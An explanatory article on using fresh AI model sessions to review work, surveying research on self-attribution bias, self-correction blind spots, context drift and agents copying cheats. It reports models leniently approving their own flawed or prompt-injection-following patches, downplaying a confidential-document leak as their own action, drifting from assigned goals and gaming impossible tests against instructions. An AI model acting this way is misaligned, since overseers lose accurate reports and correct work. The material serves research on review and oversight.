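# Fresh AI Model Instances as Reviewers: Separating Bias from Task Knowledge

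## What does a fresh instance lack, and what does it keep?

In fresh-session review, a new session of an AI model checks finished work from an earlier session of the same model without seeing the conversation that produced it. The practice is common in software development, where a programmer has one session of a coding model write a program, then gives the code to a second session and asks for a list of faults. The same procedure works for a report or a data analysis. It borrows from human peer review, in which a colleague who did not write a text often notices things its author no longer sees.

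A fresh instance is only partly like a colleague reviewing the work. A human reviewer brings a different education and different habits, whereas both sessions here run on the same model and differ mainly in the text they have to work from. The second session lacks anything in the first session's history that would have biased its judgement, along with anything there that was true and useful. It might therefore be less biased than the session that did the work, or only less informed, or both.

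### Weights, context and sessions

What a large language model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training. They hold the model's general knowledge of language, programming and the world, as well as its habits of judgement, and they normally stay fixed after a company releases the model. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model can learn a new task from examples in a conversation, but loses that knowledge before the next conversation starts. Chatbots that seem to remember their users store chat information in a separate database and look it up when they need it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

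Context is all the text a model can read at a given moment, including instructions, conversation, files, and the results of any tools it has run. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory". Anthropic's largest Claude models can hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. At every turn, the model receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies. A model that reviews its work in the same conversation therefore also reads everything it wrote while producing that work.

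How much that includes varies by model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's interface keeps this earlier reasoning in context by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward, but removes it for older models. Two "self-review" experiments that used models of different generations may therefore have tested different things.

A session is one continuous exchange with a model, and the model can read the text of that exchange when it produces its next output. Nothing passes automatically from one session to another. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A fresh instance is a new session that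 has nothing from earlier sessions except what it is given. It has the same weights as the session before it and differs only in its context.

Knowledge can still pass from one session to the next as text. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming tool Claude Code starts each session by loading instruction files that the user writes, named CLAUDE.md, and "auto memory", notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The model can also write a summary of one session for use in the next.

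However, a session that starts from a summary may still be a continuation of the old one. When a long conversation nears the context limit, the software may have the model summarise it and then replace the history with the summary, which is called compaction. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic distinguishes compaction from a reset, in which a new agent (a model working through a task with tools) starts with an empty context and a structured handoff document. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and resets fixed this while compaction did not. A compacted session continues the same line of work with a shorter history, so it does not count as a fresh reviewer.

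### What the new session receives

The artifact is the finished work, such as code, a document or an analysis, and the production session is the session that made it. Same-session review takes place in the production session, with its history in view. In fresh-session review, a fresh instance reviews the artifact without seeing this history. The fresh reviewer's brief is whatever it receives besides the artifact, such as requirements, constraints or test results.

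In Claude Code, a "subagent" is a separate instance that the main session starts for a particular job and that reports back when the job is done. According to Anthropic's documentation, a standard subagent does not receive the conversation or the files that the main session has read. It starts with a system prompt (standing instructions that frame its role), a message describing the task, the project's CLAUDE.md files and a snapshot of the code repository's state.

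| Item | Production session | Fresh instance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the knowledge and habits from training | Present | Present and identical |
| System prompt | Present | Present, though a subagent has its own |
| Project instruction files | Present | Usually present |
| Notes the model stored earlier | Present | Present in a new session, absent in a standard subagent |
| The conversation, with the wishes the user stated in it | Present | Absent unless the brief repeats them |
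| Intermediate reasoning and rejected approaches | Present on recent Claude models | Absent |
| Earlier verdicts on the work | Present | Absent |
| Facts learned on the way, such as file contents and test results | Present | Absent, though a reviewer with tools can recover some of them |

As the row on stored notes shows, a reviewer in a new session of the same project may see notes that the production session left behind, which a subagent would not have seen. A programmer who opens a new session to separate the reviewer more thoroughly may therefore pass on those notes by accident. Chat services raise the same problem. The software developer Simon Willison starts a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong, and had worried that ChatGPT's memory feature would carry the bad context across. He judged the risk much smaller after learning that the feature omitted the model's own responses.

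The task message can also pass the author's bias to the reviewer. In Claude Code, the main session writes this message, even when the user has picked the subagent by name. If that session produced the code and its history describes the code as finished and correct, the message may do the same, and the reviewer then starts from the author's account. Users who want to prevent this have to write the review instructions themselves.

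### The clean slate and the missing background

The usual advice is to use a fresh context for a fairer review. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a subagent for unbiased review because it offers a "clean slate", without the assumptions or blind spots of the main conversation, and warns that familiarity with the code can hide problems. Anthropic's best practices page likewise says that Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, explains that earlier choices remain in context in the session that produced the work, so agreeing with them is the easy way to continue, whereas a new session contains no earlier approvals or account of the work for the model to defend.

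All of this is plausible, but these pages base it on mechanism and working experience and report no measurements. Researchers have since tested the claim. A reviewer's lack of context can also be a disadvantage. Anthropic's guidance counts it as an advantage that the reviewer does not know which tradeoffs the main session weighed, which approaches it rejected and which assumptions it made. But the main session presumably rejected some approaches for good reasons, and a reviewer who does not know those reasons may recommend one of those approaches again. The main session then has to refute the suggestion or, worse, adopts it.

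Anthropic concedes part of this in its documentation. Besides the standard subagent, Claude Code has a "fork", which inherits the entire conversation, and Anthropic advises using one when any other subagent "would need too much background to be useful". On the same page, it recommends staying in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context. Willison goes further in *Subagents* and says the main value of subagents is saving space in the main context. Willison's opinion as a practitioner, again given without figures, is that the main agent is perfectly capable of reviewing its own output if it has tokens to spare.

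The Texas slides take a position in between. According to them, a new context "is not automatically smarter", and it is independent only if someone has deliberately limited the evidence and the role it receives. If the second agent reads the same story and does the same work as the first, the chance that it will find anything independently is close to zero.

### Session bias, inherited bias and task knowledge

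The word "bias" covers two different things in this debate, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

**Session bias** is a shift in judgement caused by a session's history but not justified by the evidence in it. Suppose a session calls its own design sound five times without testing it. The repetition adds no evidence, so if it makes the session more lenient towards the design, the extra leniency is session bias. A change in judgement alone does not show bias, because the evidence may justify it, as when a session becomes more confident in its code after running the tests and seeing them pass.

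**Inherited bias** is a tendency to err that lies in the model's trained weights, so every fresh instance has it. In Rajasekaran's work at Anthropic, agents asked to grade their own output tended to praise it even when a human observer would find it mediocre, so Rajasekaran gave the grading to a separate evaluator. The evaluator was still lenient, because it too was a language model and inclined to be generous towards the output of language models. In early runs it would find a legitimate problem, reason that it was minor after all, and approve the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter, and Rajasekaran found this far easier than making the original agent critical of itself. These are one developer's observations and not a controlled comparison, but they fit the definition of inherited bias. Errors that all instances of a model share are the extreme case.

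**Task knowledge** is true information about the task, gathered during the work, that makes a judgement of the artifact more accurate. It includes the user's requirements, the behaviour of other parts of the system and experimental results. A mistaken belief from the history does not count, however confidently it is held.

Starting a fresh session removes both session bias and task knowledge but leaves inherited bias unchanged. A simple comparison between a fresh reviewer and one that keeps the original session can therefore measure only the net effect. If the fresh reviewer does better, losing the bias probably helped more than losing the knowledge hurt, but the knowledge may still have been very useful. If the two reviewers do equally well, both effects may be close to zero, or both may be large and cancel out.

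### The missing null check

Session bias and task knowledge are hard to separate because a single sentence can contain either. In many programming languages, a variable can hold the value "null", meaning that there is nothing there. A program that uses null as though it were real data will often crash, so programmers add a null check, a line that tests for null first. Panaversity's *Multi-Pass Review Architecture*, a lesson from an online course on AI agents, uses a missing null check to explain why fresh reviewers help.

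Suppose a function takes a customer record and emails that customer a receipt, reading the address from the record without a null check. The history of the session that produced the function includes the sentence "we decided no null check is needed here".

In one version of the story, the production session had read the caller, the code that calls the function, and had seen that it looks up the customer and stops if it finds none. The function can therefore never receive a null value, so the sentence states a fact, and a reviewer who reads it is right to pass the code. A fresh reviewer who sees only the function reports a missing check. The report sounds sensible but is wrong, and anyone who acts on it adds a check for a case that cannot occur.

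In the other version, nobody checked the caller. The original instance wrote the sentence to get on with the job, then treated it as settled in every later turn. A same-session reviewer that accepts the sentence approves a function that will crash the first time a lookup fails. The fresh reviewer makes the same report as before, and this time the report is correct.

Panaversity acknowledges that the author of such code is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and concludes that the fresh reviewer "catches both". That is too generous, because when the author was right, the reviewer has raised a false alarm. The function and the sentence are identical in both versions, so the reviewer can tell them apart only by looking at the caller.

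A reviewer with access to the whole repository could open the caller and find out, losing little but time. It can't do that if the guarantee came from outside the code, for example if the user mentioned in conversation that another company's system always fills in the field. Knowledge can also go out of date. A session may verify the caller in the morning and rewrite it in the afternoon, making the earlier finding false and misleading anyone who still relies on it. The UT Austin slides show that when compaction repeatedly replaces one summary with another, source links, qualifiers and open questions are lost first, so a summary may well keep the decision about the null check without the reason for it.

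### Counting what a reviewer finds

Studies of review usually report three figures. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reported errors that are real. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't score well by objecting to everything. If a program has five faults and a reviewer reports a hundred, including all five real ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 5%. The ordinary average of the two is 52.5%, while F1 is under 10%.

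Take a program with ten real errors and two reviewers, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| Reviewer | Errors reported | Of these, real | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session | 5 | 4 | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| Fresh | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The two reviewers have almost the same F1 score, but the fresh one finds two more real errors and raises six false alarms, while the other raises one. Which is better depends on how serious a missed error would be and how much time people have to check reports. Panaversity warns that if eight out of ten findings in a category are noise, developers start to ignore the real bugs as well.

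A fresh reviewer that objects to the missing null check lowers its precision if the caller guarantees the value and raises its recall if the caller does not. A reviewer can also raise recall by complaining more readily, so higher recall alone does not show better judgement. Anthropic cautions that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on all of them leads to needless defensive code.

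All three figures also depend on an answer key that lists the real errors, and whoever writes the key needs task knowledge too. An experimenter who marks the missing null check as an error without reading the caller may credit the fresh reviewer with finding a real error when it has raised a false alarm.

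## Does a model judge its own work more leniently in the session that produced it?

An experimenter can test whether a model favours its own work in the session that produced it by showing the model the same artifact twice, once as its own earlier output and once as material from somewhere else. The chat format labels what the person types as "user" turns and what the model writes as "assistant" turns, so moving a piece of code from an assistant turn to a user turn changes its apparent origin without changing the code. If the model's rating also changes, the quality of the code can't be the reason.

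### One piece of work in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this comparison in three formats on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. (They count ten models but name eleven.) In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, the model received the work in a new context, as part of the user's message. The baseline is a simple kind of fresh-session review, while the other two are same-session review with a very short history. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate work more favourably in the same-session formats than in the baseline.

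The main test of correctness used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects with tests that show whether a patch (a proposed code change) solves them. The experimenters chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. The models wrote patches and rated them on a ten-point scale.

In a second test, on security, the experimenters planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers and asked for unsafe practices, such as insecure database queries. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instructions, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. They also ran tests with multiple-choice questions, stories and essays about ethical dilemmas, and AI agents that operate a computer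 or handle company email.

The bias appeared in every model, though not in every setting. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch produced by following a prompt injection when the patch appeared as its own work. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

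Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on reasoning before it rated the risk of code. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, but not consistently.

Each comparison uses the same work in different formats, so a model's general preference for its own style can't explain the difference. That preference would also affect ratings in a fresh session. Missing task knowledge is also an unlikely explanation for the code ratings, because the baseline prompt described the problem and the history in the other formats contained little more than the request and the patch. The difference therefore comes close to measuring session bias alone. But the experimenters did not test sessions that had many turns or that the software had compacted, so their figures may not hold for a programmer who has worked with a model for hours.

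### Telling good patches from bad ones

A reviewer can be lenient in two ways. Its threshold may have risen, so that it needs more suspicion before it reports a fault, or its discrimination may have fallen, so that it is worse at telling faulty work from sound work. A higher threshold is easy to correct if the shift is uniform. If a reviewer adds two points to every rating, the user can require two more points before accepting a patch, but this adjustment cannot fix poor discrimination.

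AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the faulty patches a reviewer would catch and what share of the sound ones it would wrongly flag. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sound patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half:

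AUROC = P(sound rated above faulty) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

A reviewer that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that puts every sound patch above every faulty one scores 1.

Suppose a reviewer gives two sound patches 7 and 8 points and two faulty ones 2 and 4. The sound patch scores higher in all four pairings of a sound patch with a faulty one, so AUROC is 1. It stays at 1 if every rating rises by two points. But if only the second faulty patch rises, from 4 to 8, it scores higher than one sound patch and ties with the other. A tie counts as half, so AUROC falls to 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625.

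GPT-5's ratings of its own patches followed the second pattern. Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. GPT-5 thus put about one pair of patches in a hundred in the wrong order when it saw them in a new context, and about eleven in a hundred when it rated each patch in the response that contained it. Ratings rose more for patches that failed the tests than for patches that passed, so a stricter pass mark would not fully correct the error. This is the cleanest of the AUROC comparisons because the rater was the same model throughout. However, the baseline is so close to perfect that the size of the drop may not carry over to code that is harder to judge.

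### Telling a model that it wrote the work

Telling a model "you wrote this" has very little effect on its ratings, unlike placing the work in an assistant turn. Khullar and colleagues gave models insecure patches in the baseline format and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings typically lay within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Perceived risk dropped sharply only when the model had generated the patch earlier in the same conversation.

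Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tested written labels on a much larger scale. They gave models identical answers and changed only the line that named the author. Averaged over 40 model versions, models scored an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the line named them rather than another model. Satla and Nagaraj also asked models to correct wrong answers, and all 34 versions in that test corrected every one under either label. Because the scores were perfect, the test can't rule out an effect on harder errors. Still, both studies indicate that a user who pastes code into a new session can truthfully say which model wrote it with little harm to the review.

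### Why fixed examples can mislead

Developers usually test a reviewer on examples with known faults. To test same-session review this way, a developer inserts each example into an assistant turn, as if the model had written it. This can understate the bias, which is strongest on work the model has actually just generated. Khullar and colleagues often found the bias greatly reduced or absent on work by other models or by people.

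On a set of fixed essays, seven of ten models graded more harshly when the essay was presented as their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. A developer who relied on such a test could conclude that same-session review is safe, set a threshold accordingly, and then approve too many faulty patches when the model reviews patches it wrote.

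One of the comparisons behind this warning is confounded because the rating model also changed. On fixed examples, AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, against 0.92 and 0.89 on the model's own work. But the fixed examples were GPT-5 patches rated by Claude Sonnet 4, while in the other case GPT-5 rated its own patches. Claude may be less prone to the bias, whoever wrote the code.

Khullar and colleagues provide better evidence. They had each model rate patches by every model and recorded how far its ratings moved between the baseline and a self-attributed format. This compares each rater with itself, and the baseline accounts for differences in quality between patches. The largest shifts mostly occurred when a model rated its own patches. According to an appendix, the experimenters told the raters in these runs that a different model had written the work, which adds a second difference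 between a model's own patches and the rest. This difference probably had little effect, since written labels mattered little elsewhere.

The bias sometimes appears with fixed examples too. In 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, with phishing emails and fake virus warnings, ratings shifted noticeably even though the models had not generated the actions. How much a fixed test understates the problem may also depend on whether the model can tell that text was inserted. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, disowned 9–35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences and none of its genuine ones.

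### Errors inside and outside the model's own turn

A session can miss its own mistake by rating it leniently, or by making it and continuing without a correction. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured the second kind of failure by planting identical errors either in the model's own response, which the model then continued (the internal condition), or in the user's message, which the model then answered (the external condition). In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model stopped without correcting the error when it was in its own response, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message.

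The tests contained 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error in the reasoning, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model output. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as the share of its external accuracy that a model loses when the error is its own:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

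Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 97.4% of the school problems when the error came from the user and 65.5% when the error was in its own response, a blind spot of about 33%. Its average blind spot over all three sets was 41.4%, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models without special training in reasoning.

These models knew enough to correct many of the errors. Inserting "Wait" into the response right after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. On the school problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error came from the user.

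The figures date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. The design also limits what the results show about review, because nobody asked the model in the internal condition to check anything; it could only interrupt itself. In the external condition, it replied in a new turn to a message containing a false statement. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the text's role from its position in the conversation, and so restricts the claim to conversational role.

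Planted errors may also make the problem look larger than it is. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui took errors that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as external text. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not know how to correct the rest, in which case a fresh instance would miss them too. The corrections they did make may not all be due to the change of role, because Tsui did not compare them with a second attempt in which the errors stayed in their original position.

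### When the user asks for a check

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They told the model to audit that reasoning and name any wrong result, a request missing from the earlier test. In the other conditions, they gave the same instruction but also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool result or a system block labelled "memory". They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

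They ran 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each. In ten of these, at least one external role raised the rate of explicit correction significantly, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. The results for arithmetic show how much the starting point varied:

| Model | Errors named when the claim stood only in the model's reasoning | Errors named with the best external role |
|---|---|---|
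| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning) | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93%, not a significant rise |

Taking the best of several roles for each model makes the results in the right-hand column look slightly better than they should. Chen and colleagues also selected problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim without an audit request, so the rates do not show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

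To check whether repeating a claim helps merely by drawing attention to it, the experimenters repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. The rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. With Qwen2.5 72B, plain brackets or tags that named no role raised the rate from 17% to as much as 40%, and the memory label raised it to 70%. Part of the gain thus came from marking the claim as separate, and the rest from giving it an external role. When the instruction gave a general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell to 3%.

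In all these runs, the model still had its original reasoning in context. The session that produced an artifact may therefore judge it somewhat less leniently, while keeping its task knowledge, if the user pastes the artifact back in as a new message and asks for a review. That is an extrapolation from short arithmetic and logic problems, and the experiment did not cover code review or documents.

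### Silent corrections in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, do much better on the original test. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means that the model did slightly better when the error was in its own turn. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a blind spot of −3% on the school problems, compared with 69% for its parent model.

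However, that test counted correct final answers, and a model can reach one without pointing out the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on one set of school problems with planted errors, R1 models left the error in their visible reasoning but still gave the correct final answer in 55–78% of cases. They explicitly corrected the error in less than 6%. By contrast, Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in that set and 81.9% in a harder one.

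Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary models corrected errors without reporting them. Changing the role of a wrong claim made models name it much more often, but barely changed how often their final answers were right, because they had often recomputed the correct value without comment. A silent correction is enough for someone who only wants the answer, but the purpose of a review is to report faults, and an unreported fault may stay in the artifact. A reasoning model with a blind spot near zero may therefore still fail to report the faults in its own work. Asking for an audit seems to help. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, with 10 to 13 trials per condition, DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error every time, even when the error appeared only in its own reasoning.

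### Recognition, consistency or habit

One possible reason a model would go easier on text in its own turn is that it recognises its own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token (a word or part of a word) while reading their own answers and other models' answers. Each of the five models compared was least uncertain when reading its own. The paper also followed OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The effect was practically absent after the first stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. It appeared when the developers trained the model on example answers, but at first only for text in the assistant turn. Later training extended it to text elsewhere.

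Recognition is consistent with the finding that the bias is strongest on work a model has just generated. It can't fully explain the bias, because the blind spot also appears with planted errors that the model never wrote. The role label alone seems to contribute. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical texts in assistant, user and system turns and examined the internal activity of 25 open models. In 13 of them, the activity for text in the assistant turn was distinct from the activity for the other two. When asked, seven of the 13 also answered that they had written the text in the assistant turn, although it need not have come from them. When the experimenters removed this internal difference, the models in that test mostly stopped claiming to have written the text. The study didn't measure leniency, but its results would help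 explain why a sentence about authorship in a user message has so little effect, because the sentence doesn't change the text's role.

A second explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier turns. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then asked another question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Only that single token differed between the two versions of each conversation. Across 22 open models, the inserted answer shifted the model's answer to the second question, even though the experimenter had chosen the first answer and nobody had asked for consistency. Removing one pattern of internal activity, the same for all topics, left at most 17% of the effect.

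If a patch counts as a claim that the problem is solved, a low rating contradicts that claim, so a pull towards consistency would raise the rating. This account doesn't require the model to recognise its own work, so it also covers planted text. It does not easily explain why models judged essays more harshly as their own, or why the effect was weaker on patches by other models. The pull is also not simple, since Armstrong found that for some pairs of questions, a yes to one made a yes to the second less likely. Short survey answers are also very different from code review. Comparing a reviewer's ratings when its earlier answer is shown and when it is hidden would test the idea more directly.

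Habits learned in training are the third possible explanation, and the one with the best evidence for the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning examples. Models trained on polished answers therefore see few examples of self-interruption. Further training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot on a mathematical test by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

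However, practice at self-correction does not seem to stop models from rating their own work leniently. GPT-5, a reasoning model, still overrated its own failing patches. Failing to stop and correct an error may be a separate weakness from overrating one's own work, with training habits causing the first and recognition or consistency contributing more to the second. The studies do not test these three explanations against each other on one review task, and the explanations overlap, since the recognition effect in OLMo-3 came from training.

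On any of these accounts, the tendency is in the model's weights, and text in the assistant turn triggers it. A fresh instance has the same tendency, but receiving the work in a user message doesn't trigger it. A fork in Claude Code keeps the work in the assistant's turns, so the trigger would be present from the start.

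## How do a model's views shift as a session grows longer?

A session can change a model's judgement even when the model is not reviewing its own work. During a long task, the model reads documents, messages from other agents and reports of failed attempts, and all of this is still in context when the user asks for a review. Pasting the artifact into a user message may make a model less lenient towards its own work, but it would leave this other material in context.

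### Opinions before and after a task

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions about their views before and after a task that filled the context with text. In two of the tasks, another model tried to change the first model's views by debating the opposite side or using a set persuasion technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions for these tasks were about moral dilemmas and requests that might be harmful. In the other two tasks, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or searched the web for material, without anyone arguing with it. The questions for those tasks came from political surveys.

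The experimenters also measured actions. For example, a model that expresses support for veganism might not choose a vegan restaurant when given booking tools. The experimenters used GPT-5-mini to label the position each action implied.

| Model and task | Stated view changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
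| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds with an opponent, but this is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work. Reading is closer to ordinary work, and it changed GPT-5's stated view in 13.5% of cases. Grok 4 changed the most after reading, at 27.2%. Models generally moved towards the politics of the text they had read.

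The models' tool choices also changed, though not always by the same amount as their stated views. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated views. After web research, GPT-5 hardly changed its stated views but acted differently in about a tenth of cases. A user who asks a model for its opinion may therefore miss a change in what it does. Under persuasion, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

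These experiments compared each model with its own earlier answers, not with its answers after an equal amount of neutral text. Some of the changes may come from random variation between two runs or from length alone.

### Real sessions compared with filler

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work, and copied each one at several points. They asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. A second model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant.

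In one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after filler of the same length, so length can't explain the difference. A model whose normal answer is that it has no preferences might pick Python instead. Histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be working material in general rather than particular events in one session.

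Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Starting a new session only when the current one feels long would therefore be too late to avoid the shift. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 compactions. This supports treating a compacted session as a continuation of the old one.

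However, Ding and colleagues measured tone and expressed preferences, which may have little to do with how a model judges code. The measured shift also depends on which model rates it. Five judge models differed even on the direction of the average shift across the sessions, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Among recent models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

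### Taking over from another agent

A change of goal is more serious than a change of tone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The experimenters scored drift from the assigned goal between 0 and 1:

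Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) ÷ total budget

If an agent has invested its whole budget, the score is simply the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini gave in to the pressure, but the newer models, starting from an empty history, kept to the goal for all 30 steps. The experimenters then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

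In a harder version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and ten steps of the second before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly covered stocks already held. A reviewer could make a similar mistake by carefully checking a program's latest changes while leaving an unsound design alone.

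A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, the experimenters let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal.

These results matter when someone resumes a session or hands it on. If a programmer reloads yesterday's conversation and tells the model to act as a critical reviewer, the instructions change, but the history that can bias the review remains. Passing the full transcript to a fresh instance or a stronger model carries the same risk. The stronger model has different weights and did none of the work, but it reads the same record of decisions.

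The size of the risk depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents ranked patients by insurance status under pressure to rank them by medical need. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The fund experiment with stakeholder pressure also had every model continue the same GPT-4o-mini history. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### Seeing others get away with cheating

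*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether accepted misconduct in a model's context changes what the model does next. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

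Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents didn't need to have written a cheat themselves to copy it. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the record attributed to a teammate, while 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

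An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show agents a method they would not have found or tried. Vaid's results support both explanations. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, even though the code shown was the same. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The record accurately showed how to pass an otherwise impossible test, and the agents used that information to break a rule that was still in their instructions.

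Vaid also gave agents a second problem with no teammates' work to look at. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance with 168 agents in each group. This is good evidence that a fresh session can largely remove an effect of the conversation history, though Vaid measured how agents did their own work, not how they reviewed someone else's. The effect is also not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

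### Overlooked facts in long contexts

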